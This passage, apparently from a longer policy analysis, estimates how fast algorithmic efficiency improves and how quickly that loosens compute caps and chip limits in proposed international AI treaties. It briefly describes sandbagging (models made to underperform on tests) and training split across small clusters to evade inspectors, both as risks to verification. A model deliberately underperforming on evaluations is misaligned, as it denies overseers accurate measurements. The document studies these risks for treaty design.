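The benefit of one other innovation also depends strongly on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022, in the Chinchilla paper, that parameters and training text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that following the earlier advice wasted almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP but nearly 90% of it at 2 × 10^23.

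Extrapolated to the size of runs in 2023, all these gains come to 6,930×. A revision of the paper lowers that to 3,360×. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up about 90% of the total in either version, measured in powers of ten. The extrapolation is long because the biggest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, a millionth of a large run. If the difference between the two values of α is off by a quarter, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The LSTMs may also have done worse than they could have, because few researchers have worked out how best to train large ones.

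That gains depend on scale seems more certain than their total size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested several changes on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, which lets each word draw on only some of the earlier ones, nearly doubled the compute needed in the smaller network but made almost no difference in the larger one. Three changes the team had classed as independent of compute together gave a 3.5× gain in the smaller network.

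Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits cannot stop progress, because gains of this kind work at any scale. But the same three changes produced a gain of only 1.8× in the larger network. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped well short of full training, but the result gives no reason to expect a 3.5× gain at 10^24 FLOP.

### The past rate at a fixed amount of compute

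Scale dependence can make algorithms appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a developer trains the same modern transformer every year and only increases the compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency would grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Under a cap, the 63% growth would disappear too, because the developer couldn't increase the compute.

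Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses the earlier version of these results to estimate that efficiency would have improved 155× from 2017 to 2025 if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, compared with 21,400× with compute growing as it did. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, which lowers g from over 3 to about 1.9. Nearly all of the 155× gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

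The table breaks down both totals. The transformer's gain at 10^18 FLOP is what remains after dividing the 155× by the other gains.

| Change, 2017–2025 | Gain at 10^18 FLOP | Gain at 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | about 55× | 846× |
| Chinchilla correction | about 1× | nearly 10× |
| Mixture of experts | 2× | 2× |
| Smaller changes together | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Total | 155× | 21,400× |
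| Yearly rate (g) | 1.9× | 3.5× |
| Yearly rate without the transformer | 1.1× | 1.5× |

The right-hand column matters more for a treaty, because 2 × 10^23 FLOP is only a factor of five below the proposed cap. A developer limited to that level since 2017 would still have gained about 21,400× in efficiency by adopting the new methods, because the transformer and the Chinchilla correction help most in large runs. So Forethought's slower rate applies to small runs, and Forethought notes that the doubling time would differ at another amount of compute.

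Developers couldn't repeat those gains under a future cap, because they already use transformers and balance parameters against data. Unless an equally important innovation comes along, the last row is the better guide. It gives 1.5× a year near the cap. The rate would be about 1.75× if mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, saves 7× in large runs, as one of the later studies that Forethought cites found at 10^22 FLOP.

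Even without another advance like the transformer, the 1.1× for small runs is probably too low. The NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants start from a transformer and train only small models, gave 1.6×. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Part of that gain probably came from software that keeps the chips busier, which shortens a run without reducing its FLOP.

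The results at 10^18 FLOP are also weak evidence about post-training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so the model must get some right before it can learn. Forethought cites evidence that small models level off at much lower performance under this training than large ones do. It thinks these methods probably depend on scale, though nobody has measured by how much. A model trained with 10^18 FLOP is probably too weak to benefit, but developers have trained models with 10^24 FLOP that gained a great deal from reasoning training. Other gains may shrink or reverse with scale. Filtering the training text helps in small runs, but one study found that it does harm with enough compute.

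Another reason for doubt is harder to measure. Forethought suggests that methods come from different pools, each of which becomes accessible when runs reach a certain size. If so, a cap would keep researchers working in pools they have already partly explored, where they might find less and less. But the number of good ideas left at 10^24 FLOP may differ from the number researchers found at 10^18, and nobody knows which pool is larger.

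Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than Scher and colleagues assumed, and that a treaty would have less need to restrict research. The argument is good for small runs, but for runs close to 10^24 FLOP it depends on the hope that researchers won't find another innovation as important as the transformer, which is a much weaker basis for a treaty.

### Whether researchers need large experiments

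*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations. All 36 went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers described their methods in detail. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and added up the results. He also recorded how many operations per second the hardware could perform. Nine of the innovations needed a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these nine are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic or of dividing it among many chips, so researchers could test them without training a whole model.

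Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under each of two strict caps. One limited a project to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and the other to the speed of eight H100 chips. About half of the innovations would have fit under each cap. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The treaty drafts set looser limits than either of Barnett's. By a count of his table, all 36 innovations took less than 10^24 FLOP, and 24 took less than 10^22, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no approval. These totals cover whole research papers, while the draft's limits apply to single runs, so more than 24 would probably have gone ahead without approval. Barnett could establish the hardware for 23 of the innovations, and 15 of them used no more computing power than 16 H100s provide, the largest cluster that the draft leaves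 unmonitored.

Barnett works at MIRI, which published that draft, and his result supports its case for restricting research. But other researchers can check his numbers, and the most important one is not in doubt. Sanderson and colleagues quote the original transformer paper's training compute as 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the smaller model and 2.3 × 10^19 for the larger. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in that paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 250 times less than 10^22, so a team could have invented the transformer under the MIRI draft's compute limits without telling anyone.

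That example also shows why counting innovations is a poor way to measure lost progress. The transformer is one of 36 innovations, but it accounts for most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, and both of Barnett's caps would have allowed it. The Chinchilla experiments, at about 10^23 FLOP in total, would have exceeded the GPT-2 limit but not 10^24 FLOP. Weighting the innovations by importance therefore strengthens Barnett's conclusion, at least for the past.

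Barnett's finding that half of the innovations would survive a cap depends heavily on older work, done when everyone's experiments were small. The compute used for each innovation, excluding the nine that needed almost none, rose about 2.5-fold a year. Only one of the eight innovations from 2024 took less than 10^22 FLOP. If the trend continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and Barnett accepts that a cap at that level might then slow progress.

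It is hard to tell whether researchers needed the extra compute or just used it because they had it. Barnett thinks that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and turn to methods suited to small runs. But published papers leave out most failed attempts and much of the later work needed to confirm that a method still works in large models. He also left out post-training and anything that closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had not published.

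Small experiments can also mislead. A researcher who had tried sparse attention only in the smaller of Sanderson and colleagues' networks would have dropped it. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to use an idea at 10^27 FLOP but can test it only at 10^22. It is less serious under a cap of 10^24, because the developer needs methods that work at 10^24 and can still ask permission to test them there. Most of the methods that researchers would miss because of the cap help only in runs above it.

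### Compute or researchers as the bottleneck

Barnett's figures show how much compute past projects used, but not how much faster researchers would have worked with more. Economists approach that question by treating research as production from two inputs, compute for experiments and researchers' labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing experiments, and progress can continue with fixed compute. If σ is below 1, extra labour is of little use without more experiments.

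Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and researchers between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so the change in mix should show how well one replaces the other. The companies bought so much more compute per employee that the estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that the two are good substitutes.

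Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, this time assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models and counting how many of those a company could afford. Each such experiment had become more expensive, because the best models had grown faster than the price of compute had fallen. This calculation gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

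The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had a single report of how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments had never changed. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

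In their second version, a treaty that caps single training runs might speed up the discovery of methods for use under the cap, even if compute is the bottleneck. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the size of the largest training runs. This number stays roughly the same while both grow, but a cap stops the largest runs from growing. If the treaty leaves companies with their chips, each of them can then run many more full-size experiments than before. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could complete about 3,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year. Research would slow for lack of compute only if the treaty also limited the total compute available for experiments or did not permit most of them.

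Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens if that total stops growing. They assumed that

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of the methods and E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the methods improve. As long as E grows at a steady rate, A settles into steady growth at λ/β times that rate. If the growth of E halves, progress in methods eventually halves too.

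When E is constant, A still rises, but its percentage growth keeps falling. If β = 1, for example, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year. Starting from the growth rate of 3.5× a year that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, efficiency would reach about 4.8 times its initial level three years into the freeze, compared with 43 times if that rate had continued.

This forecast depends on the assumption that researchers' labour is not a constraint, which Whitfill and his co-authors call contestable. They tested another part of the model, the link between training compute and the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, and found reasonable support for it in two families of AI models. That test does not show whether experiments limit discovery. In an appendix, they add labour to the equation, and progress then continues for as long as the supply of research labour grows, whether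 from hiring or from AI systems that do research.

Recent work hasn't resolved the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, but reviews evidence that AI systems increasingly help to find new methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, leaves the effect of experimental compute to future research. Treaty drafters have some reason to expect discovery to slow if all research compute is frozen, but much less reason to expect this if only single runs are capped.

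### When there is no leader to follow

The fastest rates in the earlier estimates, 16× a year and above, describe catch-up with capabilities that some model already had. When a treaty took effect, developers working under the cap would have many such capabilities to catch up with. Suppose the best model from before the treaty took 10^27 FLOP to train, a thousand times the cap. If efficiency improved 10× a year, developers would match that model within the cap in three years.

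After that, a developer whose capped model was as good as any in existence would have no leader to learn from. Without a treaty, leaders give followers a new target by training larger models, which the treaty would prohibit.

Part of the catch-up rate also comes from removing waste. The first developer to reach a capability often uses far more compute than necessary, and later developers remove the excess, which can happen only once for each capability. Under a cap, new capabilities would come from developers who already had to economise, so there would be less waste to remove.

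Catch-up might slow even before capped models match the old ones. If the best old model owes its abilities partly to methods that work well only in very large runs, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP will find those abilities difficult to reproduce. Capped models would also catch up at different times in different skills, probably early in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from automatically checked answers. Developers might also surpass the old models soonest in those skills, without a teacher.

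### A range for drafters

A drafter therefore needs one rate for capabilities that already exist and another for new ones. For existing capabilities, 10× a year is a reasonable central figure, with a range from 3× (the older estimate for pre-training) to 16× (the median catch-up rate). A cap does little to reduce this rate while the older models remain in use.

Estimating the rate for new capabilities takes more guesswork. Near the cap, pre-training methods other than the transformer gave efficiency gains of 1.5× to 1.75× a year. Adding Gundlach's separate estimate for better data, a 2- to 4-fold gain over six or seven years, raises that to about 2×. If developers also make one post-training advance as large as reasoning training, worth about 10×, every five years, that contributes another 1.6× a year, for a total of roughly 3×. The five-year interval is a guess, since there has been only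 one such advance so far.

| Capabilities | Fall in compute per year | Central figure |
|---|---|---|
| Already reached by a model from before the treaty | 3–16× | 10× |
| Beyond the best model from before the treaty | 1.5–5× | 3× |

The low estimate of 1.5× assumes no innovation as important as the transformer and almost no gains from data or post-training. The high estimate of 5× assumes that pre-training keeps its historical 3× and that post-training adds the same 1.6×. Another innovation as important as the transformer would push the rate above this range in the year it arrived. If the treaty also froze the total compute for experiments, the lower half of the range would become more likely, and the rate would probably fall over time.

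## Calculating how long a cap holds, and writing a clause to lower it

With a rate of progress in hand, a drafter can calculate how long a cap keeps a known capability out of reach. Suppose a developer trained some model with C_target FLOP, using the methods of the time. Another developer, limited to C_cap, can match that model once better methods have made up the difference, so that C_cap × g^t = C_target. Taking logarithms gives

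t = ln(C_target / C_cap) / ln(g)

where g is the yearly rate and t is the number of years since the first model.

The table applies the formula to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from China, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team. European duties begin at 10^25 FLOP. The last column is for a hypothetical model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest that might exist when a treaty took effect. The rates are the earlier estimates for pre-training (3×), combined benchmarks (6×) and catch-up (16× and 60×), along with the central figure of 10× for capabilities that some model already has.

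| Yearly rate (g) | Years to match 4 × 10^24 | Years to match 10^25 | Years to match 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 6× | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 10× | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 16× | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 60× | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The count starts from the target model's training date, not the date the treaty takes effect. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match it by about spring 2026. The MIRI team expected its agreement to take one or two years to come into force. By then the cap would be three to nine times looser than when the team proposed it, or ten to a hundred times looser if efficiency improves 10× a year.

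The result depends more on the rate than on the target. Doubling C_target adds about seven months at 3× a year, while raising the rate from 3× to 10× more than halves every figure. An error in estimating an old model's compute therefore matters much less than the disputes over g.

Nobody knows C_target for capabilities that no model has yet, so the formula can't give a date for superintelligence. It can only estimate how long a capped developer would need to get a given distance past the best existing model. At 10× a year, matching the 5 × 10^26 FLOP model takes 2.7 years. After that the developer has no leader to follow, so the central rate drops to 3× a year, and another tenfold gain in effective compute takes 2.1 years, for a total of 4.8. The total is 3.7 years at the fast ends of both ranges and 11.3 years at the slow ends. The calculation doesn't show whether a model ten times beyond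 today's largest would be dangerous.

### When the rate changes

These figures all assume that g stays constant. If one innovation cuts the compute needed by a factor s, it shortens the wait by ln(s) / ln(g). A sudden 7× gain, about what Ho and colleagues credit to the transformer, shortens the wait by 1.8 years if the background rate is 3× per year. The wait for the largest model falls from 5.7 years to 3.9, and DeepSeek-R1 falls within the cap immediately.

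Subtracting the full 1.8 years counts some progress twice, because the historical 3× already includes the transformer. Using a background rate that excludes such jumps, like the 1.5× a year for pre-training methods near the cap, avoids the double counting. At that rate, matching the largest model would take about 15 years, and a 7× gain would shorten that by almost five. A sudden innovation therefore takes more years off the time a cap holds when ordinary progress is slow. A treaty that slowed routine research would depend more on nobody making a large discovery.

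Progress could also slow down. In the case described earlier, where research compute stops growing and efficiency rises by a constant amount each year, developers who start at 3.5× a year would still match DeepSeek-R1 in 2.4 years, but a 500-fold gain would take about 400 years instead of five. Few people would expect so sharp a slowdown, and a cap on single runs wouldn't stop research compute from growing. Still, the possibility of slower progress makes the table much more reliable for the next year or two than for the next five years.

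### The same sum for chips

A cap on operations works only if nobody can reach it on chips that inspectors don't watch. Sixteen H100s, the most the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so they would take the 730 days mentioned earlier to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues also get two years, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast, at half the chips' peak speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic at half speed, the run would take four years.

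Better methods also weaken this protection. If efficiency improves 3× a year, then after three years the same result takes 1/27 as much arithmetic, and sixteen H100s can finish it in 27 days. At 10× a year, they can finish it in under 18 hours.

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, holding capability constant would require the parties to lower the cap to 10^22 FLOP within 4.2 years and the chip limit from sixteen H100s to one within 2.5 years. They would have to lower both limits together, because with a cap of 10^22 FLOP and the current chip limit, anyone with sixteen unmonitored H100s could exceed the cap in about a week.

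The 16-chip limit was already a compromise. A set that size cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so few individuals own one. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters below 100 may be quite hard to find. They mention eight chips as a possible later limit. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the limit would need to fall to eight in under eight months.

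The limit would fall to one H100, a single chip costing about $30,000, after two and a half years. After 4.6 years, it would fall to a tenth of an H100, or about 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which some gaming graphics cards already reach. The MIRI draft's definition of AI chips allows for hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, so it could cover gaming computers without any change of wording. Faster consumer chips would reach the limit sooner, because it counts operations rather than chips. At 1.5× a year, the limit would take almost seven years to fall to one H100.

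### Why the MIRI team chose 10^24

The MIRI team wanted to allow the most advanced AI that would not substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, but nobody knows how much compute that would take. The team describes its numbers as a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods that existed before the treaty, or with 10^22 FLOP and whatever methods researchers discovered illegally afterwards.

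The team also suspected that existing models were close to some dangerous abilities. Developers had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI was planning to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The team worried particularly about automated AI research because restrictions on research would be harder to verify if many people could automate it.

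A cap of 10^24 is a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and a fifth of that used for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. By the formula, if efficiency triples each year, a fourfold or fivefold margin lasts 1.3 to 1.5 years, about as long as the team expected the agreement to take to come into force. The team doesn't consider those two models dangerous, so using up the margin wouldn't be a disaster. But the cap would probably not keep capability below the 2025 level for long after the treaty began.

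Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP would leave a large margin of safety but would also be the most likely to burden developers of harmless models. The MIRI team chose the bottom of that range for a ban, by which time the largest models had grown. A higher threshold would have made violations easier to detect, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but the team decided not to give ease of detection much weight.

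Drafters could start with an even lower cap. Each tenfold reduction makes the cap hold 2.1 years longer if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, or one year longer if it improves 10× a year. But an unmonitored cluster can reach a lower cap sooner. Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP and 73 days to perform 10^23. To keep the two-year margin with a cap of 10^23, the parties would have to limit unmonitored clusters to one or two chips from the first day.

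### Who can change the cap

Article III of Miotti's draft requires a yearly review of the Moratorium Threshold, and in it the parties recognise that dangerous systems will require less compute as methods improve. Article X puts both thresholds on the agenda of a yearly conference. Article VI would make an international agency responsible for adjusting them, but it commits states only to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. The draft does not oblige the parties to lower the cap after a review, and it contains no formula for reductions and no voting rule. It is also unclear whether the conference or the agency would prevail if they disagreed.

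*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP thresholds as the MIRI draft but allows much faster changes to them. The Director-General of a new international agency may change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless an Executive Council approves keeping it longer. The council consists of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected states.

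The council has 24 hours to seek consensus, after which a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough to lower the cap even if the United States and China both object. Exempting a single medical project would be harder, because it takes two-thirds of the council.

Scher and colleagues keep the thirty-day emergency power but give the final decision to a different council. Its first members are the United States and China, it acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The text is unclear about whether a reduction stands if the council does nothing. Article XIV lets the technical body make ordinary technical changes subject to a veto, which suggests that the reduction stands, but under Article III an emergency reduction lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A drafter should settle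 this, and also whether the Director-General may reissue an expired emergency reduction, which neither draft with this power covers.

| Text | Regular review | Emergency change | Who decides in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Every year | None | Unclear |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Every three years | 30 days | Majority of a 15-member council |
| Scher and colleagues | Every three years | 30 days | United States and China, each with a veto |
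| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | No fixed date | None | European Commission, subject to objection |

In the three years between reviews, the effective cap would loosen 27-fold if algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, and 1,000-fold if it improved 10× a year. Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter.

Only the European clause is law. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technological developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, mean that it no longer reflects the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule it writes itself but that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

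Heim and Koessler think the clause's reference to hardware may rest on a misunderstanding. Cheaper computing lets more developers reach a threshold, but it doesn't make a model trained with a given number of operations any more dangerous. They also object that the clause leaves out better knowledge of the risks and changes in society's ability to cope with them. They read the Act as covering models at or above the frontier at any given time, which would mean raising the threshold as the frontier advances, whereas a ban would have to lower its threshold.

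Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but about twenty months after the Act entered into force, the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. The Commission can start the process without anyone's consent, and changing a reporting threshold has fairly low stakes. Two rival powers deciding by consensus on a ban would probably take longer.

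### A schedule or a decision each time

Heim and Koessler distinguish two ways to update a threshold. The law can fix a value and let a regulator change it, as in Europe, or it can contain a rule that changes the value automatically. One of their examples is a rule that sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. That rule wouldn't work for a ban, because once the treaty stops larger runs, the compute used for the largest model stays the same, and so does the cap.

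A treaty would instead need a rule that divides the cap by a factor r each year. The effective cap then changes by a factor of g/r a year, so the rule holds capability constant only if r equals g, the true rate of progress. The table below shows the effective cap after three years as a multiple of its original value.

| Yearly reduction in the cap (r) | True rate 1.5× | True rate 3× | True rate 10× |
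|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 27 | 1,000 |
| 3× | 0.13 | 1 | 37 |
| 10× | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1 |

Lowering the cap 3× a year would remove most of the loosening if progress is fast. If progress is slow, it would limit capped models to what an eighth of the original compute could achieve, and forbid much harmless work. Lowering it 10× a year would bring the cap down to 10^22 FLOP in two years. Of these options, 3× seems the least bad, but the rate of progress is too uncertain for a schedule that nobody can change.

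Heim and Koessler also argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how quickly a threshold should fall. For example, if defences against cyberattacks improve, society may be able to tolerate a capability that was once too dangerous. This is a good reason not to lower a reporting threshold automatically, but it is less persuasive to Scher and colleagues, who doubt that anyone could build adequate defences against superintelligence.

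In principle, a treaty could cap effective compute instead and would not need a schedule for lowering the cap. Heim and Koessler advise against using that measure in regulation. Researchers don't agree on which performance test to use, and the result depends on which prompting techniques they allow. Effective compute also can't be measured until somebody has trained the model, so capping it would remove the main advantage of a cap on operations.

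Whether the cap falls by default probably matters more than the exact rate at which it falls. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The rule prevents either power from raising the cap alone, but a fixed cap gets looser every year, so a government that wants a looser cap only has to withhold its consent to lowering it. The country with the most efficient methods would have the strongest reason to do so, since it would gain the most from the delay.

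Drafters could instead have the cap fall by a fixed factor every year unless the council agreed to suspend the reduction. A veto would then protect the reduction instead of blocking it. A published schedule would also give developers more warning than a series of emergency orders. But governments would have to agree to years of reductions before they knew how fast methods would improve. Some might refuse to sign, or withdraw later. Both drafts with a thirty-day power allow withdrawal on twelve months' notice.

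A schedule can't account for a sudden 7× gain, so the Director-General's emergency power would still be necessary. In both drafts that have it, the only condition is that inaction would pose a security risk. A measurable trigger would leave less to argue about. For example, the cap could fall automatically when a model trained with 10^23 FLOP matches a reference model that took 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began. This would require regular testing. Heim and Koessler suggest reviewing the American reporting threshold at least every couple of months.

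### Measuring progress between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP

The MIRI draft allows training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision, partly so that the technical body can see how methods are improving. Before such a run starts, the developer must hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and estimate the total FLOP. The technical body may ask for copies of the model during training and test the finished version. Under Article XIII, those tests are the basis for deciding whether the thresholds need to change.

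The technical body could then measure the rate of progress directly. If a new model trained with C_new FLOP equals one that took C_old FLOP t years earlier, then

g = (C_old / C_new)^(1/t)

If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP matched one trained with 10^24 FLOP two years earlier, the efficiency gain would be about 3.2× a year. Inspectors would know the new model's compute, data and methods exactly, whereas most published estimates rely on guesses about all three. They could also run the same tests on every model, including tests that no developer had seen.

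This would still miss a lot of progress. Supervised runs may use only approved techniques, so they would mostly show better data and better use of known methods. Secret techniques would appear only if someone carelessly used them in a supervised run. Developers don't have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP. Because some methods save more compute in larger runs, results from the bottom of the band may not hold at the top.

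Developers would also have a reason to hide good results. If an unusually efficient model causes the cap to fall, its developer loses the right to train a bigger one. Heim and Koessler warn that companies could deliberately make a model do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Access to the code and to copies of the model saved during training would make this harder, though probably not impossible. Testing models from before the treaty would also help, since Scher and colleagues expect new ways of prompting could make an old model perform much better.

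The two drafts with a monitored band differ on what happens if the inspectors can't keep up. Under the book's draft, a run may begin if the agency hasn't answered within thirty days, although the agency can extend that period. The MIRI draft doesn't let a run begin until inspectors from both the United States and China have approved it in writing. The MIRI rule is safer, but either country could use it to delay the other's research.

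Under both drafts, the technical body can also pause a whole class of training runs, which would tighten the rules faster than changing the cap. Pausing every run above 10^23 FLOP would have almost the same effect as lowering the cap tenfold, and the thirty-day limit doesn't obviously apply to such a pause. In the MIRI draft, the United States or China could still veto the pause.

### Models and chips above a lowered limit

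If the parties to a treaty lower a cap, they have to decide what to do with models that were legal when developers trained them. Miotti's draft bans possessing models above the cap as well as training them, so if the parties lowered the threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, everyone who had a model trained with an amount of compute between those two figures would be breaking the law. If developers had released a model's parameters publicly, copies could be on computers all over the world.

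Some past treaties set limits below what states already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991, which led to the removal of more than four thousand nuclear warheads. Officials could count ships and warheads and watch workers take them apart, but deleting one copy of a model leaves any other copies intact.

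The MIRI draft avoids most of this problem because it limits training rather than possession. A model trained legally at 5 × 10^23 FLOP would apparently stay legal after the cap fell to 10^23, but other developers could keep learning from it. A lower cap would therefore slow the next models without undoing the progress in existing ones. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would also have to fall, or developers could keep improving old models with more compute than the law allowed for new ones.

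A rule is also needed for runs already in progress, because a large run can last for months and an emergency reduction could make it illegal halfway through. The drafts contain no such rule. One solution is to let a run finish under the cap that applied when inspectors approved it, unless the technical body orders a pause. That would be fair to developers, but it could encourage them to start large runs shortly before each scheduled reduction. Limiting how long an approval remains valid would reduce that problem.

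For chips, the MIRI draft gives states 120 days after the treaty takes effect to move every cluster above the limit into a monitored facility. Owners keep their chips and use them remotely. The draft sets no new deadline for clusters that exceed the limit later. If the limit fell from sixteen H100s to eight, the authorities would have to find and move a new group of small clusters, which Scher and colleagues expect to be the hardest to find. If the limit kept pace with efficiency gains of 3× a year, they would have to repeat the search every seven or eight months, each time for clusters half as large.

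## Drafting a restriction on efficiency research

Each time the parties to a treaty lower a compute cap, they also have to find and monitor smaller groups of chips. They would have to do this less often if algorithms improved more slowly, and the most direct way to slow that improvement is to restrict the research behind it. Scher and colleagues propose this in Article VIII of their draft. They admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that a treaty limiting only computing power would still let AI improve through better algorithms.

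### Why MIRI would restrict research

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting efficiency research. The most familiar is that steady progress would force inspectors to watch ever smaller clusters. The strength of this argument depends on the rate of progress, which is disputed. At 5× a year, the fast end of the range for new capabilities, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from sixteen H100 chips to one in under two years, and governments could hardly keep up. At 1.5×, the same drop would take almost seven years, and lowering the limit might be enough without any ban on research.

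Progress also comes in jumps, as it did with the transformer. Scher and colleagues worry most about future innovations that get much more out of fine-tuning or the compute a model uses to answer. They argue that if progress ran at a steady 3× a year, governments would see the agreement weakening and could respond, whereas a jump might come with little warning. This seems the best of their arguments, because it holds even if the average rate turns out to be low. But a research ban would struggle to prevent such a jump, because it would have to stop the project responsible before anyone knew the project was important.

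The last reason concerns approaches other than deep learning, the method of training large neural networks used to build today's models. Scher and colleagues mention hand-written symbolic rules, genetic algorithms and systems based on maps of the brain's wiring. They expect such approaches to need far less compute. If so, a compute cap would not stop them. Their evidence is thin. They point out that people learn from much less data than current AI systems do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible, but not that researchers are close to finding them.

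### What Article VIII covers

The opening sentence of Article VIII limits the restriction to research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of the agreement. The article then lists four categories, two on designing and making AI chips and two on training.

The category most relevant to efficiency covers improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI systems. An improvement counts if it would make models significantly more capable, in the direction of superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to build them. Small improvements therefore fall outside the category, and methods for running models rather than training them appear to as well.

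The second training category covers methods of distributing a training run across many sites, if they would let someone develop ASI outside monitored facilities. Even when these methods save no compute, they threaten the agreement because a developer could divide a large run among clusters too small for inspectors to watch. The category also includes training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute thresholds. Applying that phrase requires judging a method's purpose, and a developer could always say that a method which needs less compute was meant to save money.

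Article VIII exempts research on specific applications, provided it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels. The parties also agree to encourage such work, and the examples include drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. "Scientific discovery" is an odd example to include, because an AI system that could make discoveries in any science could presumably do AI research too, and automated AI research is one of the things the MIRI team fears most. The condition about general capabilities would probably exclude such a system, but a party could cite the example to argue that it is exempt.

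### Controlled and prohibited research

A Research Controls division in the agreement's technical body would classify all restricted research as controlled or prohibited. States would have to monitor controlled research, make it available to the division for review, and prevent any entity in their jurisdiction from doing prohibited research. Article VIII contains no test for telling the two apart and no rule for projects the division hasn't yet classified, so the agreement might not prohibit any research on the day it took effect. Article I also forbids states to permit activities that materially advance toward ASI, but only "as described in this Agreement," so that ban also depends on the unfinished classification.

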